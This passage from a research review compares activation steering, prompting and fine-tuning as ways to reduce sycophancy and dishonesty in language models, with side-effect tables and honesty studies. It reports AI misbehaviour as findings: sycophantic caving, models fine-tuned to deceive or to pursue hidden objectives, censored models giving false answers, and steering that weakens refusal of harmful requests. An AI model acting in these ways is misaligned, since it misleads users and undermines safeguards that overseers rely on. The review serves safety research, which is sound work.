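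A test that distinguishes reduced sycophancy from contrarianism needs both users who are right and users who are wrong, on questions the model can answer without help. On matters of opinion, it needs users on both sides. It should challenge the model's right and wrong answers, sometimes with real evidence and sometimes with none, and let the model reason before answering. Some prompts should be neutral, since those produced Buchan's largest loss of justified agreement. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the model.

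Tests need to score whether the model agrees separately from whether it states the correct fact. For yes-or-no questions, measuring the probabilities of both answers would show changes that an agreement rate near 100% would miss.

The test also needs a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that steering suppresses fewer than 1% of justified agreements, a researcher would need to test about 300 true claims and find no failures. If a steered model agrees with eight out of eight true claims, its failure rate could still be as high as 31% at the same confidence level.

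The gains and losses should be weighted by how often each situation arises. Suppose a model agrees with 100 statements from its users, 10 of them sycophantically and 90 with good reason. If steering reduced the sycophantic agreements by 89% and the justified ones by 14%, as in Buchan's main test, it would remove about 9 sycophantic agreements and 13 justified ones.

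## Effects on behaviors that were not targeted

Steering against sycophancy may also change behaviors that have nothing to do with agreement, such as how thoroughly a model answers or how readily it refuses a harmful request. Researchers look for these side effects by steering one behavior, scoring many others and tabulating the changes. Here is an invented example, with scores from 1 to 4:

| Steered toward | Change in humor | Change in brevity | Change in caution |
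|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | +1.0 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Brevity | +0.1 | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| Caution | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.9 |

Each row shows the effects of one steering vector, with the intended effect on the diagonal and the side effects in the other cells. Steering toward humor makes replies longer here, but steering toward brevity makes them slightly funnier.

Most of the published evidence describes how steering other behaviors affects sycophancy, but someone who wants to reduce sycophancy needs to know how steering with a sycophancy vector affects other behaviors.

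### Sycophancy as a side effect

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B toward fewer refusals, less hallucination or less social bias. They steered toward fewer refusals to study how easily a model's safeguards can fail. Three of their five steering methods, including CAA, add a vector to the model's activations. The other two, DIM and ACE, remove the part of each activation that lies along a direction or reset that part to a typical value.

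Siu and colleagues then tested the steered models on 18 datasets. They never steered sycophancy itself, but they tested for it with 110 prompts, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply dishonestly reinforced the user's views.

Their side-effect score, which they call entanglement, is the root mean square of the changes on the n datasets outside the steered category:

entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)²]

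If three scores stay the same and a fourth falls by 10 points, entanglement is √(100/4) = 5. It would also be 5 if the fourth score rose by 10 points, so the researchers separated harmful changes from beneficial ones. Harmful changes made up 84% of the sum of squared changes. The table shows entanglement in percentage points, averaged over methods and models.

| Behavior measured | Steered toward fewer refusals | Steered toward less hallucination | Steered toward less bias |
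|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviors, including sycophancy | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Misconceptions and distorted paraphrases | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Siu and colleagues conclude that social behaviors are the most vulnerable. That is clearly true when steering removes refusal, which made models significantly more sycophantic and more inclined to foster a false sense of friendship. The evidence from hallucination and bias steering is weaker. Random changes raise the score because squaring keeps them from canceling out. If steering changed the verdict on 10% of 110 prompts at random, the expected score would be about 3 points, and harmful changes would make up about 50% of the squared total. For social behaviors, the harmful share was 99% under refusal steering, but only 62% under hallucination steering and 67% under bias steering.

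Successful steering against hallucination usually had small side effects. The main exceptions came from steering against "intrinsic" hallucination, in which a model contradicts the text it was given. This caused large changes in social bias and political views in Gemma and Llama, with Gemma shifting left and Llama shifting right. Across all hallucination experiments, political shifts ranged from 28 points left to 25 points right.

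The side effects depended on the steering method as well as the target behavior. When the researchers steered Llama against unsupported factual claims, PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination, while CAA made it worse.

The study did not score coherence, and it limited replies to 64 tokens, too short to show the gradual breakdown that occurs in longer text. Its main safeguard was to discard settings that changed the model's first-word probabilities too much on ordinary instructions (a KL divergence above 0.1). Without this filter, steering against refusal or hallucination often more than doubled the side effects.

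Incoherent replies probably don't explain why sycophancy rose when steering removed refusal, because they are unlikely to count as flattery. The lack of a coherence score is a bigger problem for any apparent improvement, since incoherent replies could also lower measured sycophancy.

Siu and colleagues also tried steering only when a prompt resembled the target category. For refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering and had much smaller side effects. It worked less well for intrinsic hallucination in Llama, where the steered model still became more biased and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

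### A matrix of 67 behaviors

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured a much larger table in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their 67 behaviors include empathy, humor, asking for clarification and writing tests for code. They filled in each row as follows:

1. Build a vector from about 50 pairs of prompts that express or suppress the behavior. Check that it reliably changes that behavior. This worked for 52 behaviors in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen.
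2. Find the widest range of coefficients that doesn't produce degenerate text, judged by perplexity and repetition.
3. Generate four replies to each of 96 prompts at five strengths within that range. The prompts cover vague requests, coding, questions about documents, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests.
4. Have a judge model score every reply on all 67 behaviors, in most cases from 1 to 4.
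5. Fit a straight line to each behavior's scores as the coefficient changes, then multiply its slope by the width of the range.

Side effects were statistically significant in 33% to 50% of the pairs, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behavior. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the strongest in Gemma 3 4B exceeded one point. In a small control experiment, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

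Many of these side effects reflected a single trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, which accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. A vector that made a model volunteer more suggestions also tended to make it give more examples and explain more background. Reply length accounted for at most 19% of the variation, so the trade-off involved more than word count.

The scores depend heavily on the judge. A second judge model largely agreed with the first. But when one of the researchers rated samples for 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher's ratings met the preset standard for agreement with the judge on only four behaviors.

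Neither sycophancy nor honesty is among the 67 behaviors. The closest to low sycophancy are resisting a false premise and correcting a misconception, and the closest to honesty are disclosing uncertainty and keeping claims within the evidence. All four could be steered in Gemma 3 4B, but the paper shows their rows mainly as colored cells, with the numbers in a separate data release. It does report that steering that model toward disclosing uncertainty made its answers less thorough. A vector that makes a model disclose more uncertainty could therefore also make it less helpful.

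### Why vector similarity is a poor guide

In two studies, the angle between two steering vectors was a weak predictor of how steering one behavior affected the other. Ong and colleagues measured the angle with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on held-out behaviors, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. Raj's smaller study had a similar result.

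The angle between two steering vectors can't reliably predict side effects, partly because the effects often differ depending on which behavior is steered. Steering Gemma 3 4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle is the same in both cases, so it can't predict both results. In 18% to 26% of the pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs.

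Asymmetry can't be the whole explanation, because most pairs had matching signs. Another reason is that some behaviors change easily under almost any steering. The behavior being measured explained, by itself, 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of side effects.

The angle also ignores what later layers do to the steering vector. Ong and colleagues estimated this from ordinary, unsteered replies. They first fitted a matrix W that predicts the activations four or five layers after the steered layer from those at the steered layer. They then trained a probe r for each behavior, a direction in the later layer that predicts the judge's score. The forecast for steering with vector v is

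predicted side effect = (Wv) · r

Suppose that v = (1, 0) and the probe for refusal is r = (0.2, 1). Their dot product is v · r = 0.2, which suggests slightly more refusal. But if the intervening layers turn v into Wv = (0.5, −1), the forecast becomes Wv · r = 0.5 × 0.2 − 1 × 1 = −0.9, a large drop in refusal.

For the tenth of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine similarity got the sign right 66% to 75% of the time, and the difference between it and the method was too small to distinguish from chance. The method was better than cosine similarity at ranking behaviors from most increased to most decreased, with average rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 compared with 0.14 to 0.28. But the top tenth of its predictions included only about a fifth of the largest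 measured effects.

Forecasting makes most sense for screening many vectors. Measuring the full matrix took about 128,000 replies per model, while the forecasting method needed 1,288 to 2,039. But a developer with a single vector can measure its whole row with 96 × 20 = 1,920 replies, about as many as the forecast requires.

### Loss of refusal and its repair

A steering vector can also make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, even if the vector was made for something harmless. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) measured this loss of safety and developed a way to repair it. ICML lists the paper as *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*.

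Researchers added steering vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness to three models. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests, averaged over the three traits and seven kinds of test.

| Model | Unsteered (%) | Original vector (%) | Known refusal direction removed (%) | Learned direction removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
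| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Earlier work had identified a direction in the activations that controls refusal, so an obvious repair is to remove that direction from the steering vector. This helped only a little, probably because refusal depends on several directions. Li and Kasneci instead searched for the direction that was doing the damage in each vector. If r is that direction, with length 1, the repaired vector is

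v* = v − (r · v)r

rescaled to the original length of v. For example, if v = (3, 4) and r = (0, 1), removing r leaves (3, 0), which rescaling turns into (5, 0).

The search adjusts r so that, for harmful requests, refusal words are at least as likely as in the unsteered model. It must also keep the intended effect of steering and not increase refusals of harmless requests. Without these two constraints, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points in one experiment with Llama.

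With the constraints in place, the repaired vectors had on average 88% to 113% of the original effect, depending on the model. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals rose by at most about 3 points over the unsteered model. The search takes about 90 minutes on one high-end graphics processor for the two smaller models, far more computing time than making the original vector.

Li and Kasneci also tested a sycophancy vector, but only in Qwen 2.5 7B and only with a positive coefficient, which steers toward sycophancy. Harmful compliance rose by 10.6 points, from 24.5% to about 35%, but the sycophancy score rose by only 0.05 from a baseline of 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. A large increase in sycophancy therefore can't explain the rise in harmful compliance. A vector for concise replies also raised harmful compliance, by 8 points.

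Repairing the sycophancy vector brought harmful compliance to 5.5 points below the unsteered level. A shortcut that removed the average of the directions learned for the other three traits left it 4.7 points above that level. The damaging directions overlap, but each vector seems to need its own repair.

### What changes when the sign is reversed

Subtracting the sycophancy vector to make a model less sycophantic may strengthen refusal in some models but not others. Subtracting the vectors for the other three traits lowered average harmful compliance by about 8 points in Qwen 2.5 7B and 5 points in Qwen 2.5 14B, but raised it by about 3 points in Llama, to roughly triple its low baseline. With the repaired vectors, Llama's rate was slightly below the baseline.

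The effects on knowledge were also asymmetric. In Qwen 2.5 14B, subtracting the three vectors lowered scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, by between 4 and 10 points, while adding them raised scores by about 1 point. In the CAA paper's MMLU check, subtraction likewise did more damage than addition.

Ong and colleagues fitted straight lines to their results, which implies that reversing a vector reverses its side effects. They found only modest curvature, but they deliberately kept to steering strengths at which the text stayed coherent. A developer who steers harder, or steers another model, has less reason to expect side effects to reverse in this way.

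The effects of steering other behaviors on sycophancy (its column) can't be used to infer the effects of steering sycophancy on those behaviors (its row). Siu and colleagues found that removing refusal increased sycophancy, but this doesn't imply that reducing sycophancy would increase refusal, because the effects in the two directions often have opposite signs.

Sycophancy covers several behaviors, so the vectors used to steer against it may not all have the same side effects. For example, a vector made from agreement on political opinions could affect other behaviors differently from one made from excessive praise.

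Developers would be safest measuring the row for the actual vector at the operating point they plan to use. The existing test sets need additions. Neither audit checks whether a model still agrees with users who are right, so both could miss the loss of factual agreement that Buchan found. The tests should include both harmful and harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would look safe on the harmful ones alone.

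## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Instead of steering a model, a developer can sometimes make it less sycophantic or more honest with an instruction in the prompt. Another option is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by continuing its training on chosen examples. The costs of steering matter much more if either alternative gives the same benefit without those costs.

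| Method | What the developer supplies | Access needed | Extra cost of each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction or some sample conversations | Text input | More tokens to read |
| Steering | Anything from one contrasting pair to thousands, and a search for an operating point | The model's activations | A small calculation at the steered layer |
| Fine-tuning | Usually hundreds of examples or more | The weights, or a provider's training service | Usually none |

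A fair comparison would tune each method with equal effort, then measure the loss of capability and coherence when each method changes behavior by the same amount. Otherwise a method can look harmless because it barely changes behavior. None of the comparisons below fully meets this standard.

### Standing by a correct answer

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compared steering against prompting on two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models answered questions from TruthfulQA, and the user then challenged the answers without evidence, using the same challenge as Sharma and colleagues. For the prompting comparison, the researchers prompted the models to stay truthful and not to agree blindly with incorrect statements.

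The steering directions came from probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations of one part of the model to separate sycophantic dialogues from others. Steering then pushed those activations away from the sycophantic side. In this table, a flip is a correct first answer that became wrong after the challenge, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | Gemma: first answer correct | Gemma: correct after challenge | Gemma: flips | Llama: first answer correct | Llama: correct after challenge | Llama: flips |
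|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 42.6 | 40.7 | 51.8 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| Prompt | 62.8 | 48.1 | 40.7 | 58.5 | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| Steering attention heads | 54.8 | 53.6 | 34.4 | 51.2 | 49.3 | 25.0 |
| Steering residual stream | 51.8 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 52.4 | 39.0 | 44.2 |
| Steering MLP | 50.0 | 39.6 | 43.9 | 53.8 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
| Random direction in heads | 50.0 | 42.7 | 45.1 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 42.7 |

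Prompting raised first-answer accuracy by 10.4 points in Gemma and 6.7 in Llama, while head steering hardly changed it. Users who never challenge the model would therefore gain more from the prompt than from steering. On TruthfulQA, an instruction to be truthful may work as a hint that the obvious answer is wrong.

After the challenge, head steering was ahead of the prompt by 5.5 points in Gemma and 1.1 in Llama. The percentages imply a test set of 164 questions, so those leads amount to nine questions in Gemma and two in Llama. Steering also had an advantage in tuning, because Genadi and colleagues searched over the number of heads and the steering strength but report only one prompt.

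Steering reduced flips most clearly in Llama, from 44 of 85 correct answers to 21 of 84. In Gemma they fell only from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, which could easily be chance. Most of Gemma's higher accuracy after the challenge came from correcting more wrong answers, 29 of 74 with steering compared with 19 of 78 without. In Llama, corrections stayed about the same, going from 20 of 79 to 18 of 80. This is a better result than Lee's, where steering against caving nearly eliminated corrections.

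The steered model could still sound deferential. When the user questioned its answer about whether *T. rex* lived closer in time to *Stegosaurus* or to humans, it apologized and praised the user for doing so, but then repeated the correct answer.

Genadi and colleagues also tested the head directions on other question sets. On MMLU, steering lowered Gemma's flip rate from 52.0% to 44.4%, while the prompt had no effect. Llama's rate fell from 63.9% to 58.8% with steering and to 58.3% with the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, steering lowered Gemma's rate by 0.9 points and Llama's by 6.7. The researchers did not test for wider side effects.

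### Why steering elsewhere did worse

The probes identified sycophancy almost perfectly in parts of the model where steering had little effect. In Gemma, they reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3% on the MLPs. But a probe shows only that activations contain some information, and later layers may not use it to choose an answer.

The example dialogues also included the model's second reply. If the activations came from that reply, a probe could score well by detecting a retraction the model had already written. That might explain why Aamir and Bin Adil, who looked just before the second reply, found so little.

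Attention heads may be a better place to intervene because they carry information from one token to another. Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 Gemma heads with the highest probe accuracy to the 32 with the lowest. The high-accuracy heads attended mostly to the user's disagreement and the model's apology, while the low-accuracy heads spread their attention across the dialogue. Steering the high-accuracy heads may therefore reduce the disagreement's influence on the answer, but the researchers acknowledge that the attention patterns are only correlational evidence.

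Steering the residual stream or the MLPs often damaged the text, and stronger steering did not reliably increase the effect. Steering four of Llama's MLP layers at once lowered first-answer accuracy from 51.8% to 41.5%. Some replies degenerated into phrases such as "Einstein, but Einstein". In Llama, steering either location reduced flips by about as much as steering the attention heads in a random direction, so the reduction may have come from disturbing the model.

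Resistance to pressure also seems separate from factual accuracy. Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma along a "truthful" direction from earlier research, which improved both answers but did little to reduce flips. The prompt showed a similar pattern in Gemma.

### Prompts that backfire

*Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts against sycophancy can do harm. In its test, a model reads a user's message and chooses between a principled reply and a sycophantic one. For example, a manager asks whether to write a positive review for an employee who did poor work during a divorce. Human annotators had decided which reply was better.

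The researchers wrote a separate prompt for each of 12 models, aimed at the mistakes that model had made most often. Accuracy on 75 items then fell for six of the models. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 88.0% to 78.7%, and Gemma 2 27B from 93.3% to 61.3%. GPT-4o stayed at 93.3%, and Mixtral 8×7B improved by one item.

These prompts may have made the models over-correct. For models that gave too much weight to feelings, one suggested instruction was to ignore all user sentiment and focus on logic. But the better reply about the employee's review combines compassion with honest feedback, so a model that rejects any reply that shows sympathy could choose the wrong reply.

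Steering did better, though Pandey and colleagues tested it on a different model and different items. They steered Qwen 2.5 7B at layer 20 with the difference between its activations after a correct choice and after an incorrect one. On 45 new items, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 75.8%. The breakdown of errors suggests a drop from 15 errors to 11, which is small enough to be due to chance.

"Hedged sycophancy", which uses cautious wording to avoid open disagreement, made up 64% of the errors that remained (about seven cases), up from 27% (about four). In one example, a user who is burning out asks whether his manager is right that working late every night is the only way to prove commitment, and the reply finds "some truth" in the idea. Errors involving emotional reassurance fell from about seven to two. Steering may have reduced obvious flattery while leaving a subtler kind, but there are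 too few cases to tell whether the subtler kind increased.

### Fine-tuning against sycophancy

Fine-tuning can target the influence of a user's opinion more directly. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google trained models on synthetic examples in which a claim's truth was unrelated to the user's opinion. A more recent Google method, consistency training, teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains a misleading cue.

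Take the earlier example of 18 − 12. The training procedure would be roughly as follows:

1. Ask the question neutrally and record the model's answer, 6.
2. Add a misleading suggestion, such as "I think it's 5".
3. Train the model to answer 6 to this version too.

If a user correctly suggests 6, a model given consistency training should still agree and answer 6. A uniform steering vector pushes against agreement whether the user is right or wrong. Consistency training therefore has a clear advantage in principle, although a model that learns to ignore users' suggestions might also ignore useful ones.

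According to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, consistency training raised the rate of non-sycophantic answers on MMLU from about 73% to 90%, while accuracy stayed the same or improved. A second version, which trains the model to have similar activations with and without a cue that invites sycophancy, reduced sycophancy about as much.

The same approach had worse side effects when used against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 95% to about 75%. This drop came from training against jailbreaks, so it doesn't count against the sycophancy result, but it shows that fine-tuning can also have large side effects.

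The digest also describes weight steering, a hybrid method that fine-tunes one copy of a model toward a behavior and another toward the opposite, then uses the difference between their weight changes to adjust the original model. When prompts contained misleading cues, weight steering raised the rate of correct answers from 66% to 76% without lowering baseline accuracy. Activation steering reduced performance at similar effect sizes. This suggests changing weights can harm performance less than adding a vector, although Xu and colleagues found similar trade-offs for both.

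AI agents can now develop training methods to reduce failures such as deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents propose both training data and methods. Across ten kinds of failure, the best methods significantly reduced the targeted behavior while largely preserving general capability. Steering is therefore less of a shortcut compared with fine-tuning, since a developer may no longer need to design a fine-tuning procedure by hand.

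### Honesty in models built to deceive

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (Wang et al., Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, November 2025) compares honesty methods on 32 models with different forms of dishonesty. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned these models to respond honestly to prompts that encouraged deception, using data unrelated to the tests.

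*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025* reports that fine-tuning raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and that adding a suitable prompt raised it to 65%. Steering vectors did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning. Even the best combination left the models dishonest about a third of the time.

Fine-tuning for honesty can also generalize well from modest data. *Spilling the Beans* trained GPT-4.1 on 770 examples of admitting factual errors. When questioned, the model then also admitted to hidden objectives in complex tasks. A score for detecting whether it had such an objective rose from 0 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The training made the model more honest under questioning but did not stop it from pursuing those objectives.

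Herbster and colleagues built their steering vector from similar material, 50 scenarios about admitting mistakes, and it improved honesty on MASK too. Evidently, both methods can improve honesty in settings that differ from the examples they used. But the two experiments used different models and tests, so they don't show which method generalizes better.

### Honesty in censored models

A model that researchers have trained to lie may differ from one that lies for other reasons. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. The researchers asked them 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave true ones, which suggests that they knew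 the facts.

For each question, Casademunt and colleagues collected facts from an uncensored model, over 1,500 in all. A judge model then checked which facts each answer mentioned or contradicted. The main comparison used Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Three approaches worked best:

- **Few-shot prompting** puts sample conversations before the question. The researchers used 16 correct answers that the model itself had given to TruthfulQA questions.
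- **Next-token completion** leaves out the markers that normally separate the user's turn from the model's. The model instead continues a document that contrasts a censored AI with an "Unbiased AI".
- **Honesty fine-tuning** trains the model on honest replies about subjects unrelated to the censored ones.

Fine-tuning had its largest effect on the smaller model. Over ten answers to each question, the share of facts it stated rose from 26% to 73%. The training data contained none of those facts, so the model must have learned them before fine-tuning. Steering improved results less reliably than the three leading methods, and no method eliminated false answers.

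It is less clear that the successful methods made the models more honest. Sample conversations helped even when they were random chats unrelated to truthfulness. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and replies, also helped, although honesty data worked better. Both methods may work partly by weakening the model's censorship training. But fine-tuning on the same instructions with replies written by DeepSeek made the models less honest.

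*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes an experiment that trained models on either true or false answers to questions such as whether a text's author was male or female, then tested them on Casademunt and colleagues' censorship questions. Training changed the models' answers by the same amount whether the labels were true or false. A rise in honesty scores after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to value the truth. Training on false labels as a control would show whether the honest content of the data matters.

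This distinction may not matter much for getting information out of a censored model. Few-shot prompting and next-token completion, the methods that need the least compute, also greatly increased honesty in three larger models, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. Casademunt and colleagues didn't try steering or fine-tuning on these three because of their size. Even with open weights, access to a model's activations can be expensive.

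### Steering toward general traits

Prompting has also done better in broader comparisons. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared prompting, several kinds of fine-tuning and many steering methods on two Gemma 2 models. The models had to answer an ordinary instruction while bringing in a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each steered layer had 500 concepts, with 144 training examples per concept.

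A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluently it read. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which a single low rating lowers sharply. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. A method therefore couldn't score well by forcing the concept into incoherent text.

Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning. Only one steering method, ReFT-r1, was competitive with them. It trains a vector to make the desired replies more likely while also learning to detect the concept. Features from sparse autoencoders did worse than simple differences of averages.

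This ranking may not carry over to sycophancy. A prompt can easily get a model to mention a bridge, and developers train chat models to follow such instructions. Prompting a model not to give in to pressure may be harder, as Gemma's unchanged flip rate suggests.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of control reduces accuracy. The study tested Auto Steer, a commercial tool from Goodfire that chooses sparse-autoencoder features from a plain-language description of the desired behavior. It steered Llama models toward 14 behaviors, including humor, empathy and skepticism, while they reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. Behavior and coherence scores run from 1 to 5.

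| Model and method | Behavior | Coherence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, none | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4 |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy far more than the prompt did, to about 18 points below the unsteered level in the smaller model and 12 points below it in the larger. Steering the smaller model to be educational lowered accuracy especially far, to 24.7%, about what guessing would achieve. Some of the loss came from broken text, because Sprejer and colleagues counted replies without a properly marked answer as wrong.

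But the prompt also changed behavior much less. In the larger model, it raised the average behavior score by only 0.02 points, compared with 0.48 for Auto Steer, so its lack of side effects is less impressive. Many behavior scores were also high from the start, since answers to academic questions tend to be professional and analytical.

Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, which is a reasonable way to test the product but a poor way to test what steering can do. If damage grows with the square of the coefficient, as the theory predicts for small coefficients, a weaker setting could have kept much of the effect with far less damage. A stronger prompt might also have changed behavior more. The study shows that these default settings were bad, but not which method does less damage for the same change in behavior.

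### How much better vectors would help

*Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, the post that accompanies Herbster and colleagues' paper, responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that steering's success depends mainly on the contrasting examples and the choice of layer. It cites AxBench and Wang and colleagues' study. If this is right, weak results may be due more to badly made vectors than to a limit of the method.

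AxBench's examples look poorly suited to computing a steering vector from a difference of averages. GPT-4o-mini wrote the replies that contained the concept, while the Gemma model that Wu and colleagues planned to steer wrote those that didn't, and the two sets answered different instructions. The vector would therefore include differences in writing style and subject matter, which CAA's matched pairs largely cancel out. The benchmark also covered only two layers in each model.

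Yet ReFT-r1 became competitive using the same examples and layers, so at least some of the other vectors' weakness must come from how the researchers calculated them. This supports the general claim that better vectors would help, but not the narrower claim that data and layers are the main problem.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) show how much the choice of vector can matter. They matched sparse-autoencoder features to topic tags from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On AxBench's scoring system, the chosen features came close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but still did worse than prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen say that prompts can seem an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions. That objection matters for research into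 how models work, but a developer choosing a method has no reason to discount the advantage this training gives prompts.

The evidence on contrast data for honesty is mixed. Casademunt and colleagues tried a steering vector made from a single pair of replies, one admitting to deceptive intent and the other denying it, a method that Wang and colleagues had found effective. They made a second vector from 306 pairs, each with the same reply after an instruction to be accurate and after an instruction to be inaccurate. The two vectors performed similarly, so adding more pairs did not help.

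Both vectors may still have been built from the wrong contrast. They came from models instructed to deceive, while the censored models gave false answers without such an instruction. The 306 pairs also had identical replies, so the difference may reflect the instruction more than the act of lying. Casademunt and colleagues also tried only two layers, halfway and three quarters of the way through each model. In Herbster and colleagues' full search, Llama's best layer was earlier than either.

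A similar doubt applies to Genadi and colleagues' results for the residual stream. They steered with the probes' weights, whereas Casademunt and colleagues used a difference of averages because earlier research had found that it steers better. A better vector might therefore shrink the large gap between attention heads and the residual stream.

These comparisons therefore quite likely understate what steering can do, but there is little evidence that better vectors would make it outperform the alternatives. Genadi and colleagues report the best results for steering relative to prompting, but they tested small models on few questions with a single prompt. In Herbster and colleagues' layer search, an honest prompt made Llama more honest than steering did under a deceptive prompt. Steering had the harder task because it had to overcome the deceptive prompt, whereas the honest prompt replaced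 it. A developer who controls the prompt can replace a deceptive one, and so has less reason to steer than a developer whose users can write their own instructions.

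## Steering combined with prompting and fine-tuning

Developers can combine steering with prompting or fine-tuning. If the other method already reduces sycophancy or dishonesty, a smaller steering coefficient may be enough, and the vector should then do less damage to capability and coherence. Developers can also apply the vector only during training.

| Combination | When the vector acts | Tested on |
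|---|---|---|
| Steering with a prompt | During each reply | Sycophancy and honesty |
| Steering a fine-tuned model | During each reply | Sycophancy and honesty |
| Training a model to tolerate steering | During training and each reply | Sycophancy |
| Preventative steering | During training only | Sycophancy |
| Representation tuning | Never, because training builds its direction into the weights | Honesty |

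### Adding steering to a prompt

The CAA paper included an early test of this combination. Panickssery and colleagues wrote system prompts that encouraged or discouraged each behavior, then steered Llama 2 13B Chat at layer 13 with multipliers of 1 and −1. The table shows the average probability of the sycophantic answer over 50 questions.

| System prompt | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
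|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Encourages sycophancy | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Discourages sycophancy | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Combining the discouraging prompt with subtracting the vector gave the lowest score, but it was only 0.01 below subtraction alone. Adding the vector should have raised the score, but it also lowered it under all three prompts. Some of the drop from subtraction may therefore be an effect that any disturbance would cause, as Kelkar and colleagues found in Qwen.

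The combination worked much better for corrigibility. The discouraging prompt lowered the corrigibility score from 0.57 to 0.53, subtracting the steering vector lowered it to 0.45, and doing both lowered it to 0.32. Panickssery and colleagues concluded that steering adds to prompting for most behaviors, but sycophancy is one of their weakest examples.

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, found a larger benefit for sycophancy. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA in which the user suggested a randomly chosen answer. Their anti-sycophancy prompt told the model to use its own judgment instead of blindly following the user. They also ran MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended, multi-turn questions, with GPT-4 scoring the answers out of 10. Negative coefficients steer away from sycophancy.

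| Prompt | Coefficient | Chose suggested answer (%) | Correct with a suggestion (%) | Correct without one (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 71 | 28 | 35 | 6.53 |
| Ordinary | −1 | 41 | 37 | 37 | 6.45 |
| Ordinary | −1.5 | 28 | 33 | 33 | 6.13 |
| Anti-sycophancy | 0 | 56 | 34 | 34 | 6.45 |
| Anti-sycophancy | −1 | 18 | 32 | 31 | 6.33 |
| Anti-sycophancy | −1.5 | 9 | 23 | 24 | 6.10 |

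With both the prompt and a steering coefficient of −1, the model chose the suggested answer only 18% of the time, but it was less accurate than with prompting or steering alone.

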